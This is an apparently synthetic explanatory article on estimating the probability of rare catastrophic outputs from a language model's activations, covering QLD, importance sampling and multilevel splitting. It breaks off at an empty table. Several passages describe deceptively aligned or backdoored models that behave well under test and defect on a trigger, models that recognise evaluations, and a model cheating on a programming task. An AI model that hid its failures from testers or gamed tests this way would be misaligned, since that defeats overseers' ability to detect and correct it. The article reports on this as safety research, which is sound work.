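# Estimating the probability of catastrophic AI behavior from a network's internal activations

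## Why testing on sampled inputs misses rare and conditional failures

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine-learning model's output has a given property when that property is too rare to count by running the model on samples. Researchers in AI safety study it because some failures would be unacceptable even once, and a developer who sees no such failure in a hundred thousand test inputs still knows little about whether one will occur in the next billion. Some researchers look for evidence about failures that nobody has yet observed in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

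Mark Xu set out the problem in 2024 in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment. Wu and Hilton (2024), two of the center's researchers, then stated the problem formally in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* and tried several estimation methods on small language models. Later work has adopted their formal statement.

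### The problem and its vocabulary

The statement has three ingredients. The model M takes an input x and returns an output M(x). The input distribution D is a formally specified source of inputs, so that "draw x from D" has a definite meaning. The catastrophe detector C is a test that returns 1 if an output counts as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is then

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

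which is the share of inputs from D on which the model produces something the detector flags. The number means nothing apart from the D and C that someone chose. Xu reserves the word "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian does not, bad as that is. The definition treats M as deterministic, but this costs little generality, since one can count any random choices the model makes as part of the input.

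For a language model, x is a piece of text. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then processes these lists, each computing new numbers from the previous layer's output using weights set during training. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. The network uses the last activation to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the model decodes deterministically, it outputs the token with the highest logit. In the small models that Wu and Hilton used, an activation has 512 numbers and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens.

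Everything that decides the next token passes through the last activation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses this to rewrite the event "the model outputs token t" as a condition on the activation vector, that the logit of t computed from it exceeds every other logit. We can then ask which activations cause a failure and how often inputs from D produce them, instead of asking which texts cause it. In the paper's experiments, C only checks the next token, returning 1 when it is a particular target token. Real catastrophes would take many tokens and probably some interaction with the outside world.

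### What counting can show

The usual way to estimate a failure rate is to draw n inputs from the input distribution D, run the model on each, and count the failures. This works well when the rate is well above 1/n. When the rate is far below 1/n, the count is almost always zero, and the tester learns only an upper bound on the rate.

If a model's true failure rate is r, it passes all n independent random inputs with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n for large n. At any higher rate, the model would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. The constant depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many records in a large collection match a criterion, uses the same derivation at 90% confidence and gets 2.303/n.

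Wu and Hilton limited each of their methods to 65,536 model runs. If that many sampled runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/65,536, or 4.6 in 100,000. The true rate could still be as high as one failure in 22,000 uses, which is too high if a single failure would be catastrophic. Lowering the bound to one in ten billion would take about 30 billion runs without a failure.

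Testers who see no failures also can't distinguish between very small failure rates, such as Wu and Hilton's example of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰. In 65,536 runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 7 in a million at the higher rate and ten billion times smaller at the lower, so testers would almost certainly see none in either case. But over a trillion runs in use, a model with the higher rate would produce about a hundred failures, while one with the lower rate would almost certainly produce none.

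*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a deployment with more than a billion users running agents continuously, where even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can lead to many failures. Tests use far fewer inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which is large for this kind of test. If some type of failure never appeared in a random sample of that size, its rate could still be as high as 5.5 in 100,000. When OpenAI revised the card six days after release, it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

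### Failures that depend on a cue

The 3/n bound applies only when the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs that matter. Xu gives an example in which they do not.

Suppose a powerful AI engineering assistant receives a project description and suggests an action. Its developers want useful suggestions, but never a proposal for something like a doomsday device. They can run a catastrophe detector during training, but running it on everything the assistant produces afterwards is impractical, so they cannot simply filter the outputs. If the assistant gives sound advice whenever the input looks like part of a test, and proposes the device only when the input looks like a real chance to do harm, testing could find no failures. Xu calls such a system deceptively aligned, meaning that it is malign and pretends to be benign.

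In input-conditioned defection, a model behaves well on most inputs but harmfully on those that carry a particular cue, the trigger. This can arise from deception or from a backdoor that somebody planted through the training data. Hilton (2025) gives a simple example in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the center's work. A model infers the year from the dates on news articles in its input and behaves exactly as its developers wish until the year is 2032.

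Such a failure is dangerous because its frequency can change abruptly while the model stays the same. Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in ten million but later in one real input in a thousand, and the model always fails when it appears. The failure rate in use is then ten thousand times the rate in testing. A tester with 65,536 samples would see no failures more than 99% of the time, and would then calculate a 95% upper bound on the failure rate that is about one-twentieth of the rate in use. The calculation is correct, but the bound applies only to inputs drawn from the test distribution.

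Researchers have now measured whether models can tell a test from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior on a safety test, which checks whether a model heeds warnings, with their behavior in similar situations from anonymized logs of real coding work. The models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of runs in real use.

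In the same study, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, so we can't assume that models behave better when tested. The difference seemed to depend on the purpose that a model attributed to the test. Runs in which the model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs in which it guessed that the point was to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen studied only six models and matched tests to real cases only roughly. Still, a failure rate measured in a test that the model recognizes may be higher or lower than the rate in use, and more samples from the same test will not correct the error.

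Some evidence also suggests that a cue can make a model behave better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a programming task on which Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 often cheats. When peralice added a line at the top saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Cheating on a programming task is also far less serious than a catastrophe. But the behavior depends on a cue, as the engineering assistant's does, and it is common enough to measure by ordinary sampling. The hard cases are those in which no sample with the cue shows the bad behavior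 and nobody knows what the cue is.

### Why searching for failures has the same limit

In addition to random sampling, developers use red teams, which are people or programs that search for inputs on which the model fails, and adversarial training, which trains the model on the failures found until it handles them properly. Both are much more efficient than random sampling, but they depend on the search finding a failing input. Importance sampling has the same limitation. It draws inputs from a distribution that favors failures and then reweights the count to recover the original probability, so if none of the sampled inputs causes a failure, the estimate is zero.

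Xu lists three ways a model could still behave catastrophically after adversarial training. Users may accidentally enter inputs that the red team never considered. Some users may deliberately search for inputs that cause catastrophic behavior, with more resources than the red team had. And a capable model may avoid acting catastrophically in situations it classifies as training. Wu and Hilton add that training against one search method generally protects only weakly against others.

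A red team may struggle to produce an input that sets off a hidden trigger even if it has guessed what the trigger is. To expose the model that waits for 2032, the team needs documents that look as if they come from 2032. Hilton points out that changing the dates on a set of articles would probably leave inconsistencies elsewhere in the text, and that an intelligent system could notice them and conclude that it was being tested. A trigger based on a cryptographic hash function would be even harder to set off. Such a function turns any text into a scrambled string, and is quick to compute but very hard to reverse. The model could easily check whether its input hashes to a long string of zeros, but a red team would find it practically impossible to construct such an input.

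Xu suggests treating the red team's methods for producing inputs as a random process, D, and asking how likely the team was to find a failing input rather than whether it found one. A search that finds no failures may still have had a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one. Anyone who could estimate that chance could use it to compare models, and could train a model to reduce it. Wu and Hilton see such training as a generalization of adversarial training, because lowering the estimate would not require a concrete failure.

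Activations from ordinary runs may contain information about a failure that occurs in none of them. Hilton imagines a model with three neurons (single entries in an activation vector), one of which checks the president's name while the others check other details. The model behaves harmfully if all three fire together. If each fires on one input in a thousand, a tester would see each neuron fire about 65 times in 65,536 runs, enough to measure its rate, but would almost certainly never see all three fire at once. If they fire independently, the probability of failure is one in a billion. The tester can calculate this without observing a failure, but the result depends entirely on the assumption of independence and on someone having noticed that these three neurons matter.

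### The argument from rare mistakes

This approach may still work on a deceptive model, because Xu argues that even a model that tries to recognize tests probably has a nonzero probability of failure on test inputs. The model has to judge whether each input is a test, and however accurate it is, it will likely get some of these judgments wrong. When it mistakes a test for a real opportunity, it does the harmful thing in front of the testers. Its probability of catastrophe on D may still be far too low for sampling or adversarial training to reveal.

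A benign model has no comparable source of failures, because catastrophic actions are complicated and a system would not design a working doomsday device by accident. So the deceptive model's probability of catastrophic action should be far larger than the benign model's, even though both are tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that the two probabilities are 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimator that could be wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction would still put the deceptive model at 10⁻²¹ or above and the benign one at 10⁻³¹ or below. Because of this gap, Xu thinks a rough estimate could be enough. The estimator would only have to detect that the model acts harmfully on purpose under some conditions, not measure how often a benign model fails by accident. This tolerance for error matters because computing such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard in general, which means that no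 efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none to exist.

The premise that a model sometimes mistakes a test for real use is plausible for current models. In the OpenAI study that Infobae describes, between 16.3% and 43.0% of test runs contained no written remark about an evaluation, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. If a deceptive model made mistakes that often, a tester could find its failures by plain sampling. The argument is meant for a model that errs once in a trillion inputs. Nobody has measured an error rate that low, and a model that misbehaves only after one specific event that D never imitates might make no mistakes on D.

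The argument also requires a detector that has at least a small chance of recognizing the catastrophic actions the model would choose, and that raises false alarms on benign models less often than deceptive models misbehave by mistake. Otherwise the comparison fails, even if the estimate is accurate.

Researchers have used activations in three ways to address failures that no test input has triggered. The first is to estimate the probability of failure, either from a statistical model of the activations or by deduction from the network's weights. The second is to search the space of activations for failures. The best-known method of this kind is latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations to make it misbehave and trains it to behave well regardless. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that this method also works without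 a failing input. The third is to flag unusual runs by checking whether the computation behind an output differs from the computation on inputs that the developers trust. Only the first approach produces an estimate of Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]. The second produces a retrained model, and the third produces warnings about individual runs.

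## Fitting a distribution to the final layer and reading its tail

A tester who has seen no failures can still fit a distribution to the model's activations on the sampled inputs, extend it beyond the samples, and calculate how much of the distribution falls where the model would fail. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation and apply it to the end of the network, where activations turn into logits. They describe it as non-constructive because it gives a probability without producing an input that causes the failure.

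The simplest version, which Wu and Hilton include as a baseline, is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). For each sampled input, GLD subtracts the highest logit of any token from the target token's logit. The difference is zero when the model outputs the target and negative otherwise. GLD then fits a Gaussian (a bell curve) to these differences and calculates the share of the curve at or above zero. If the differences average −10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero lies five standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is about 3 in 10 million. This estimate is fragile because it depends on the tail of the curve, while nearly all the data lie in the middle. With a standard deviation of 2.2 instead of 2, it would be almost ten times higher, and it could be much further off if the true distribution is not Gaussian. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with four adjustable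 constants, which they fitted using target tokens whose true probabilities they already knew.

### Splitting and recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each recorded activation into two parts and pairs parts from different runs to make activations that no run produced. It treats the two parts as independent but does not assume a bell curve.

To use it, run the model on n inputs from D and record the final activation v each time. Some entries of v vary far more than others, and many rise and fall together. Whitening removes both patterns. It is a linear change of coordinates after which the activations have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations. Compute the mean μ of the recorded activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which lists how strongly each pair of entries varies together. Then find a matrix A with AAᵀ = Σ and replace each v with

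u = A⁻¹(v − μ).

In these coordinates, the components of u along two directions are uncorrelated exactly when the directions are perpendicular, so splitting u into two perpendicular parts makes the parts uncorrelated.

The acceptance region S is the set of whitened activations that would make the model output the target token. Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of v, so the target outscores any one other token on one side of a flat boundary. S is where the target outscores all 48,261 other tokens, so it lies on the target's side of every boundary and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

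The average activation is at the origin in whitened coordinates, so the shortest vector in S is the point closest to the average at which the model outputs the target. If the activations were exactly Gaussian, it would also be the most likely activation that produces the target. Wu and Hilton approximate this point by repeated projection. They take a point outside S, pick at random one of the conditions it violates, and move the point just far enough to satisfy that condition. They repeat this until the point lies in S, then move it 1% closer to the origin and continue, for at least 200 steps.

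Let d be the vector of length one in that direction. Each activation then splits into

u = a·d + b,

where a is a single number measuring how far u reaches toward the acceptance region, and b is the remainder, which varies in the other 511 dimensions. If a and b are independent, the a from one run and the b from another make an activation just as typical of D as the ones that the model actually computed. So n runs give n² synthetic activations, and the estimate is the share of them that lie in the acceptance region:

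(1/n²) × the number of pairs (i, j) for which a⁽ⁱ⁾·d + b⁽ʲ⁾ lies in S.

With n = 65,536 there are 4.3 billion pairs, too many to check one by one for each target token, but sorting makes the count fast. If b is fixed at its value from one run and a varies, the point a·d + b moves along a straight line. Because S is convex, the line is inside S for a single interval of values of a, or for none. Each of the 48,261 conditions puts one limit on a, so the ends of the interval are easy to calculate. Once the n values of a are sorted, a binary search finds each end in about 16 comparisons, and subtracting the two positions gives the number of values in between. Once the intervals are known, counting how many of the 4.3 billion pairs fall in S takes about two million comparisons. Most of the compute then goes to running the model n times.

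The sorting trick works because a is a single number. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), which includes this work, notes that cutting the activation into k parts of any size would give nᵏ synthetic activations, but the sorting trick would no longer work. Wu also tried replacing the samples of one part with a fitted Gaussian. This always gives an estimate above zero, even when every synthetic activation is far from the acceptance region, but it performed worse than ordinary QLD.

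### What recombination gains

Suppose a and b are single numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation one), and the model fails when a + b is above 6. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the threshold lies 4.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of failure p is about 1.1 in 100,000.

A tester who counts failures directly in 1,000 samples expects to find 0.01 on average. QLD recombines the samples into a million pairs, of which 11 should exceed the threshold on average. The largest of 1,000 values of a is typically about 3.2, and so is the largest b. These two values almost never occur in the same run, but QLD pairs them, giving a sum of about 6.4. At least one pair exceeds the threshold in more than four out of five such experiments, while direct counting finds a failure in about one in ninety.

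The estimate is still noisy because the million pairs are not independent samples. One unusually large a appears in a thousand of them, so the number of hits has a standard deviation of about 16 around its mean of 11. The tester gets an order of magnitude at best, but direct counting would almost certainly have given zero.

The gain disappears if only one part matters. Suppose the model fails whenever a is above 4.24, whatever the value of b. This has the same probability, 1.1 in 100,000, but replacing the b in a pair now has no effect. In about 99% of experiments, none of the 1,000 values of a is above 4.24, so none of the million pairs counts as a failure. In the remaining 1%, one value is above 4.24, so all 1,000 of its pairs count as failures and the estimate is one in a thousand, about 90 times too high. The average number of failures is still 11, but the tester learns no more than from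 counting failures in the original samples.

Wu and Hilton work out how many samples QLD needs to get hits consistently in examples like these. When a and b contribute equally, it needs about p^(−1/2) samples, which is about 32,000 for a probability of one in a billion. If b counts twice as much as a, so that failure depends on a + 2b, it needs about p^(−5/9), or about 100,000 for the same probability. If only one part matters, it needs 1/p, or a billion, the same as direct counting.

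This is why QLD searches for the shortest vector. Since a has one dimension and b has 511, most choices of direction would leave b with nearly all the influence over the output, and QLD would do little better than counting. The chosen direction has to affect the output far more than average. Wu and Hilton tried other candidates, including the direction in which the target's logit rises fastest and the average of the acceptance region under a Gaussian, before settling on the shortest vector.

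### Methods that search for failing inputs

Wu and Hilton compared activation extrapolation with two forms of importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of the input x under D, and q(x) its probability under the new distribution, which favors failures. Then

Pr[M(x) = t], with x drawn from D, equals the average of (p(x)/q(x)) · 1[M(x) = t], with x drawn from q,

where 1[M(x) = t] is 1 if the model outputs the target token t and 0 otherwise. If the new distribution makes a certain input a thousand times more likely, a hit on that input counts for only a thousandth. The formula is exact for any q that can produce every failing input, but the estimate is useful only if q makes failures common enough to appear in the sample.

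Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token at each position separately. The gradient of the target's logit indicates roughly how much the logit would rise if a given token stood at position i. ITGIS averages this over many inputs to get a score sᵢ, and then samples the token xᵢ at that position with probability proportional to

pᵢ(xᵢ) · exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

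The temperature T controls how strongly the sampling favors high-scoring tokens. The scores and the sampled inputs depend on each other, so ITGIS alternates between sampling inputs and updating the scores over 256 batches of 256 inputs, then averages the estimates from all the batches.

Because ITGIS treats positions separately, it may miss failures that depend on a combination of tokens, for example if the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring the whole input with the target's logit M_t(x) and sampling inputs with probability proportional to

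p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the space of inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk, over the long run, visit each input in proportion to its probability under the distribution. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that get past a model's safety training. They ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each, and used the next 2,048.

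### The benchmark

Wu and Hilton presented their comparison at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers; transformers are the type of network behind current language models. They defined eight input distributions, which produce texts of 21 to 34 tokens. One gives strings of hexadecimal characters, others give English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and one gives "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Each distribution chooses the token at each position independently, so the texts are mostly gibberish. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four distributions and finalized them before testing on the other four, where the results were similar.

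To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted how often each token came out. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The hexadecimal distribution had only 159 such tokens on the 2-layer model and 135 on the 4-layer model, so they used all of them. The rarest targets appeared about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, and Parulekar and Liu calculate that a measured probability of 10⁻⁹ has a standard error of about 48%. The methods' errors are much larger, often exceeding a factor of ten.

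Direct counting cannot reliably detect even the most common targets with the budget of about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls per target. In the best case, recombination would give QLD the equivalent of 65,536² samples, which is over a billion, so it could detect targets across the whole range.

The score is the Itakura–Saito loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q (here a number, not a sampling distribution), the loss is

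p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss at one in a billion as at one in a hundred thousand. It penalizes underestimates more, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and several of the methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton therefore corrected each estimate x to a·xᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, separately for each method and input distribution, and tested each correction on held-out tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting the correction requires true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use. The correction also hides some errors. If a method's estimates were always exactly 50 times too high,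 the correction would divide them by 50 and the method would get a nearly perfect score. The losses therefore measure how well a method's estimates predict the true probabilities after calibration, not how accurate the raw estimates are.

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row is for a method that gives every token the same, optimally chosen estimate. Direct counting would get this score, since it would almost always return zero and the correction would turn every zero into the same number.

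| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

A method would get a loss of 2.62 if its estimate for every token were about 36 times too high. QLD's loss of 2.16 on the 4-layer model corresponds to estimates 23 times too high, and MHIS's 1.48 to estimates 11 times too high. GLD is barely better than the constant. QLD clearly beats both on average, and the two forms of importance sampling beat QLD. The methods' averages rank in the same order when Wu and Hilton score them by the squared error of the logarithms, which treats over- and underestimates alike.

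QLD's performance varies widely between distributions, which the averages don't show. On the 4-layer model, QLD reduces the loss from 2.70 to 1.57 for English words but only from 2.48 to 2.43 for hexadecimal strings, and it does worse than the much cruder GLD on three of the eight distributions. QLD has the lowest loss of any method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish words on the 1-layer model.

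QLD's advantage over the constant also shrinks as the models get deeper, from 32% on the 1-layer model to 18% on the 4-layer model. ITGIS weakens too, but MHIS does not. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens, which would favor MHIS over ITGIS. Three small models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no evidence that QLD would improve with scale.

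A software error may account for part of QLD's deficit. Wu and Hilton noticed minor bugs in how their search for the shortest vector handled numerical tolerances, but did not expect them to affect the results. Parulekar and Liu fixed an error of this kind and found that QLD then did better than the published figures. In their own comparison, which scores the estimates without the correction, QLD does better on average than both ITGIS and MHIS.

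### Why more samples stop helping

When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more than 65,536 samples, its performance improved but leveled off while still worse than importance sampling. Because b influences the output more than a does, the estimate is noisy, but this imbalance does not shift its average, so enough samples would remove the error it causes. The remaining error must come from the assumption that a and b are independent.

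Whitening guarantees only that a and b are uncorrelated, which implies independence if they are jointly Gaussian but not in general. Suppose again that a is a standard normal variable and that the model fails when a + b is above 6, but that b now equals either a or −a, depending on a coin flip. Then b is also a standard normal variable, and it is uncorrelated with a. But when b equals a, the model fails if a is above 3, so the true probability of failure is about 67 in 100,000. QLD would pair values of a and b from different runs, treating them as independent, so its estimate would approach 1.1 in 100,000 as the number of samples grew, which is about 60 times too low.

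Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If inputs that produce a large a always produce a small b, their sum might never exceed 6 in a real run, but QLD would pair a large a from one run with a large b from another and count a failure. On the benchmark, QLD's errors are mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimates most for the rarest tokens, and they point to the fact that a few entries in real activations take extreme values far more often than they would under a Gaussian. Whitening rescales these entries but does not make them Gaussian or independent. In a safety test, an overestimate causes a false alarm, which is usually better than a missed failure. But QLD can also underestimate, as the coin-flip example shows.

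Even if the independence assumption holds exactly, QLD cannot estimate arbitrarily small probabilities. Its smallest nonzero estimate is 1/n², or about 2 in 10 billion for 65,536 samples. It counts a failure only if one run produced a large enough a and another produced a b that completes it, so it leaves out activations whose parts never appeared in any run.

### The case for methods that need no failing input

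Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation extrapolation than in importance sampling, mainly because importance sampling, like red-teaming, depends on finding a failing input. Parulekar and Liu observed that ITGIS and MHIS often found no failing input for the benchmark's rarest tokens and returned zero. A probability can be easy to estimate even when finding a failing input is practically impossible, as with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Also, training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate would amount to ordinary adversarial training, while activation extrapolation might offer a new way to make failures rarer.

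The benchmark does not really test this argument. Every target token came up in the 4.3 billion random runs, so each has failing inputs that a gradient-guided search has a fair chance of finding. The models are also small, and their training did not reward hiding failures. Importance sampling does best under these conditions, but that is little evidence of how it would do on failures that no search can find. The results do not support QLD in such cases either, because checking an estimate requires a known true probability, and Wu and Hilton could get one only by counting failures on random inputs.

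QLD also has practical advantages that are not reflected in its scores. It can reuse the same 65,536 runs for every target token, because only the direction d and the acceptance region change. ITGIS and MHIS need new runs for each target, so 256 targets take at least about 17 million runs. Parulekar and Liu found that, once the activations were available, QLD needed one to two orders of magnitude less computation per target than the methods that search inputs. The Alignment Research Center notes that QLD and GLD also work with any input distribution that one can sample from, while ITGIS requires the tokens to be independent. However, more advanced sampling methods in the literature might have done better than ITGIS and MHIS. The center did not try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation.

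Extending QLD to realistic failures would be harder than extending it to realistic inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that the formal definition covers more than single tokens. For instance, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES". Importance sampling could in principle handle such an event, since it only requires running the model and checking the result. But QLD relies on the failure being a convex region in the space of one final activation. Code has many tokens, each with its own final activation, and there is no reason to expect the activations that lead to a bug to form a convex region. Wu also acknowledges that fitting only the end of the network gives up whatever one could learn from the computation in earlier layers.

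## Sampling rare activations in stages

QLD can only recombine values that appeared in its sample. Multilevel splitting can produce values outside its initial sample by approaching the failure in stages. At each stage, it keeps the samples closest to failing and generates new ones near them, repeating this until some samples fail.

### Replacing one rare event with several common ones

The method needs a score s that measures how close a sample comes to failing, where a score of zero or more counts as a failure. The tester sets a series of K rising thresholds, L₁, L₂ and so on, the last of which is zero. A sample that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so the probability of failure is a product:

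Pr[s ≥ 0] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] × Pr[s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[s ≥ 0, given s ≥ Lₖ₋₁].

If there are eight thresholds and one sample in ten passes at each stage, the product is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. The tester measures eight one-in-ten events instead of one one-in-a-hundred-million event. With 10,000 independent samples at each stage, the product has a standard error of about 8.5%. Direct counting would need about 14 billion samples to match that precision.

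Each factor after the first is harder to estimate because it requires samples that have already passed the previous threshold. Splitting copies the samples that passed until the population is back to its original size. It then moves each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the threshold. With too few steps, the copies stay close to the few samples they came from, and the estimate of the next factor is unreliable.

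Splitting, like importance sampling, dates from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). The estimate varies least when every factor is about the same size, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014). Adaptive versions therefore set each threshold during the run, so that a chosen share of the current samples passes. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved that the adaptive estimate is right on average if the new samples at each stage follow exactly the right distribution, which in practice they do only approximately.

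Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied adaptive splitting to the inputs of neural networks. In one test, they used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, and checked 172 properties that earlier work had shown the network could violate. For eight of the properties with the rarest violations, direct counting found none in ten billion samples, while splitting found at least one violation for all 172 properties. Splitting typically took about 3 seconds per run, compared with 3 minutes for counting. They also estimated how often small random changes to an image would change a classifier's answer, and their estimates matched the direct counts wherever counting was feasible.

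These inputs are continuous, so a copy can move a little in any direction. Text can't be changed this gradually because tokens are discrete, but some recent methods still search over text. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples more from promising partial responses to a fixed prompt, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the staged product to prompts and responses when the tester cannot see the model's internals. Parulekar and Liu instead searched over activations, which are continuous.

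### Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting

The GA-AMLS method begins like QLD, with whitened activations from 65,536 inputs, but it takes each activation one step earlier, before the final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. A sampler that moved normalized activations would have to preserve a fixed constraint that they all satisfy. Starting earlier avoids this because the model normalizes each new activation afterwards.

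The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the score is above zero. Splitting only needs a way to calculate this score for any given activation. Unlike QLD, it does not need the acceptance region to be convex.

GA-AMLS also needs a probability distribution over activations, including those far from any it has recorded. Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian in the middle but has much heavier tails. With the five degrees of freedom they chose (fewer degrees mean heavier tails), a value above 5 has a probability of about 2 in 1,000, compared with about 3 in 10 million under a standard Gaussian. The data determine the whitening, but every whitened coordinate gets the same Student-t distribution, and the method still treats the 512 coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge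 this assumption and argue that their version is at least explicit and easy to replace with another distribution.

The sampling starts with 2,000 of the recorded activations. At each level, GA-AMLS sets the threshold at the 0.6 quantile of the current scores (or at zero, once the quantile gets that high), discards the activations below it and copies survivors at random until there are 2,000 again. It keeps a much larger share than the 10% that Webb and colleagues kept, so it needs more than twice as many levels to reach the same probability. Each activation u then makes 900 attempted moves of the form

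u′ = u + h · ∇log π(u) + √(2h) · ξ,

where π is the fitted density, h is the step size and ξ is random Gaussian noise. The gradient points toward activations that the fitted distribution makes more likely. For a single coordinate it equals −6u/(5 + u²), so it pulls a coordinate at 10 back with a strength of about 0.6. A Gaussian would pull it back with a strength of 10. If the new activation scores below the threshold, GA-AMLS rejects it. Otherwise it accepts or rejects the move by the same kind of rule as MHIS, so that over many steps the activations follow the fitted distribution above the threshold.

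The gradient only keeps the activations plausible under the fitted distribution, while the rising thresholds push them toward the acceptance region. Once the threshold reaches zero, GA-AMLS estimates the probability by multiplying together the shares of activations that survived each level.

The gradient makes the moves more efficient. In tuning, the best purely random moves had a median loss 2.10 times that of the best gradient-guided moves, even with twice as many steps. The procedure is still slow. On the 2-layer model, GA-AMLS took about 408 seconds per target token and QLD took 1.33, once the activations were available. GA-AMLS was also three to seven times slower than the methods that search inputs.

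### A loss that sets the cost of underestimating

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score raw estimates, including zeros, without the correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities. For this they introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss for one token is

p^(α−2−γ) × ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The integral adds up the error between the true probability and the estimate, giving more weight to values of t near zero. The constant α controls how much more. At α = 1.5 the loss is almost symmetric, and an estimate ten times too high or too low gives a loss of 3.0. Above 1.5, the loss is larger for underestimates. At α = 2, with the other two constants at zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss.

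The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. In the comparison at α = 1.5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 for one at 10⁻⁵. The optional constant γ gives rarer events more weight. For the same relative error, tokens of all rarities count about equally at γ = 0, while a token ten times rarer counts ten times as much at γ = 1.

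The loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator gets the best expected score by giving its honest best estimate.

### Why the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS on the same benchmark as the earlier methods. On average, its estimates are closer to the true probabilities than QLD's, which are mostly too high. But GA-AMLS is less consistent from one token to the next, and some of its estimates are thousands of times too low. The table gives the average SPB loss over the eight distributions, with γ = 0.

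| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
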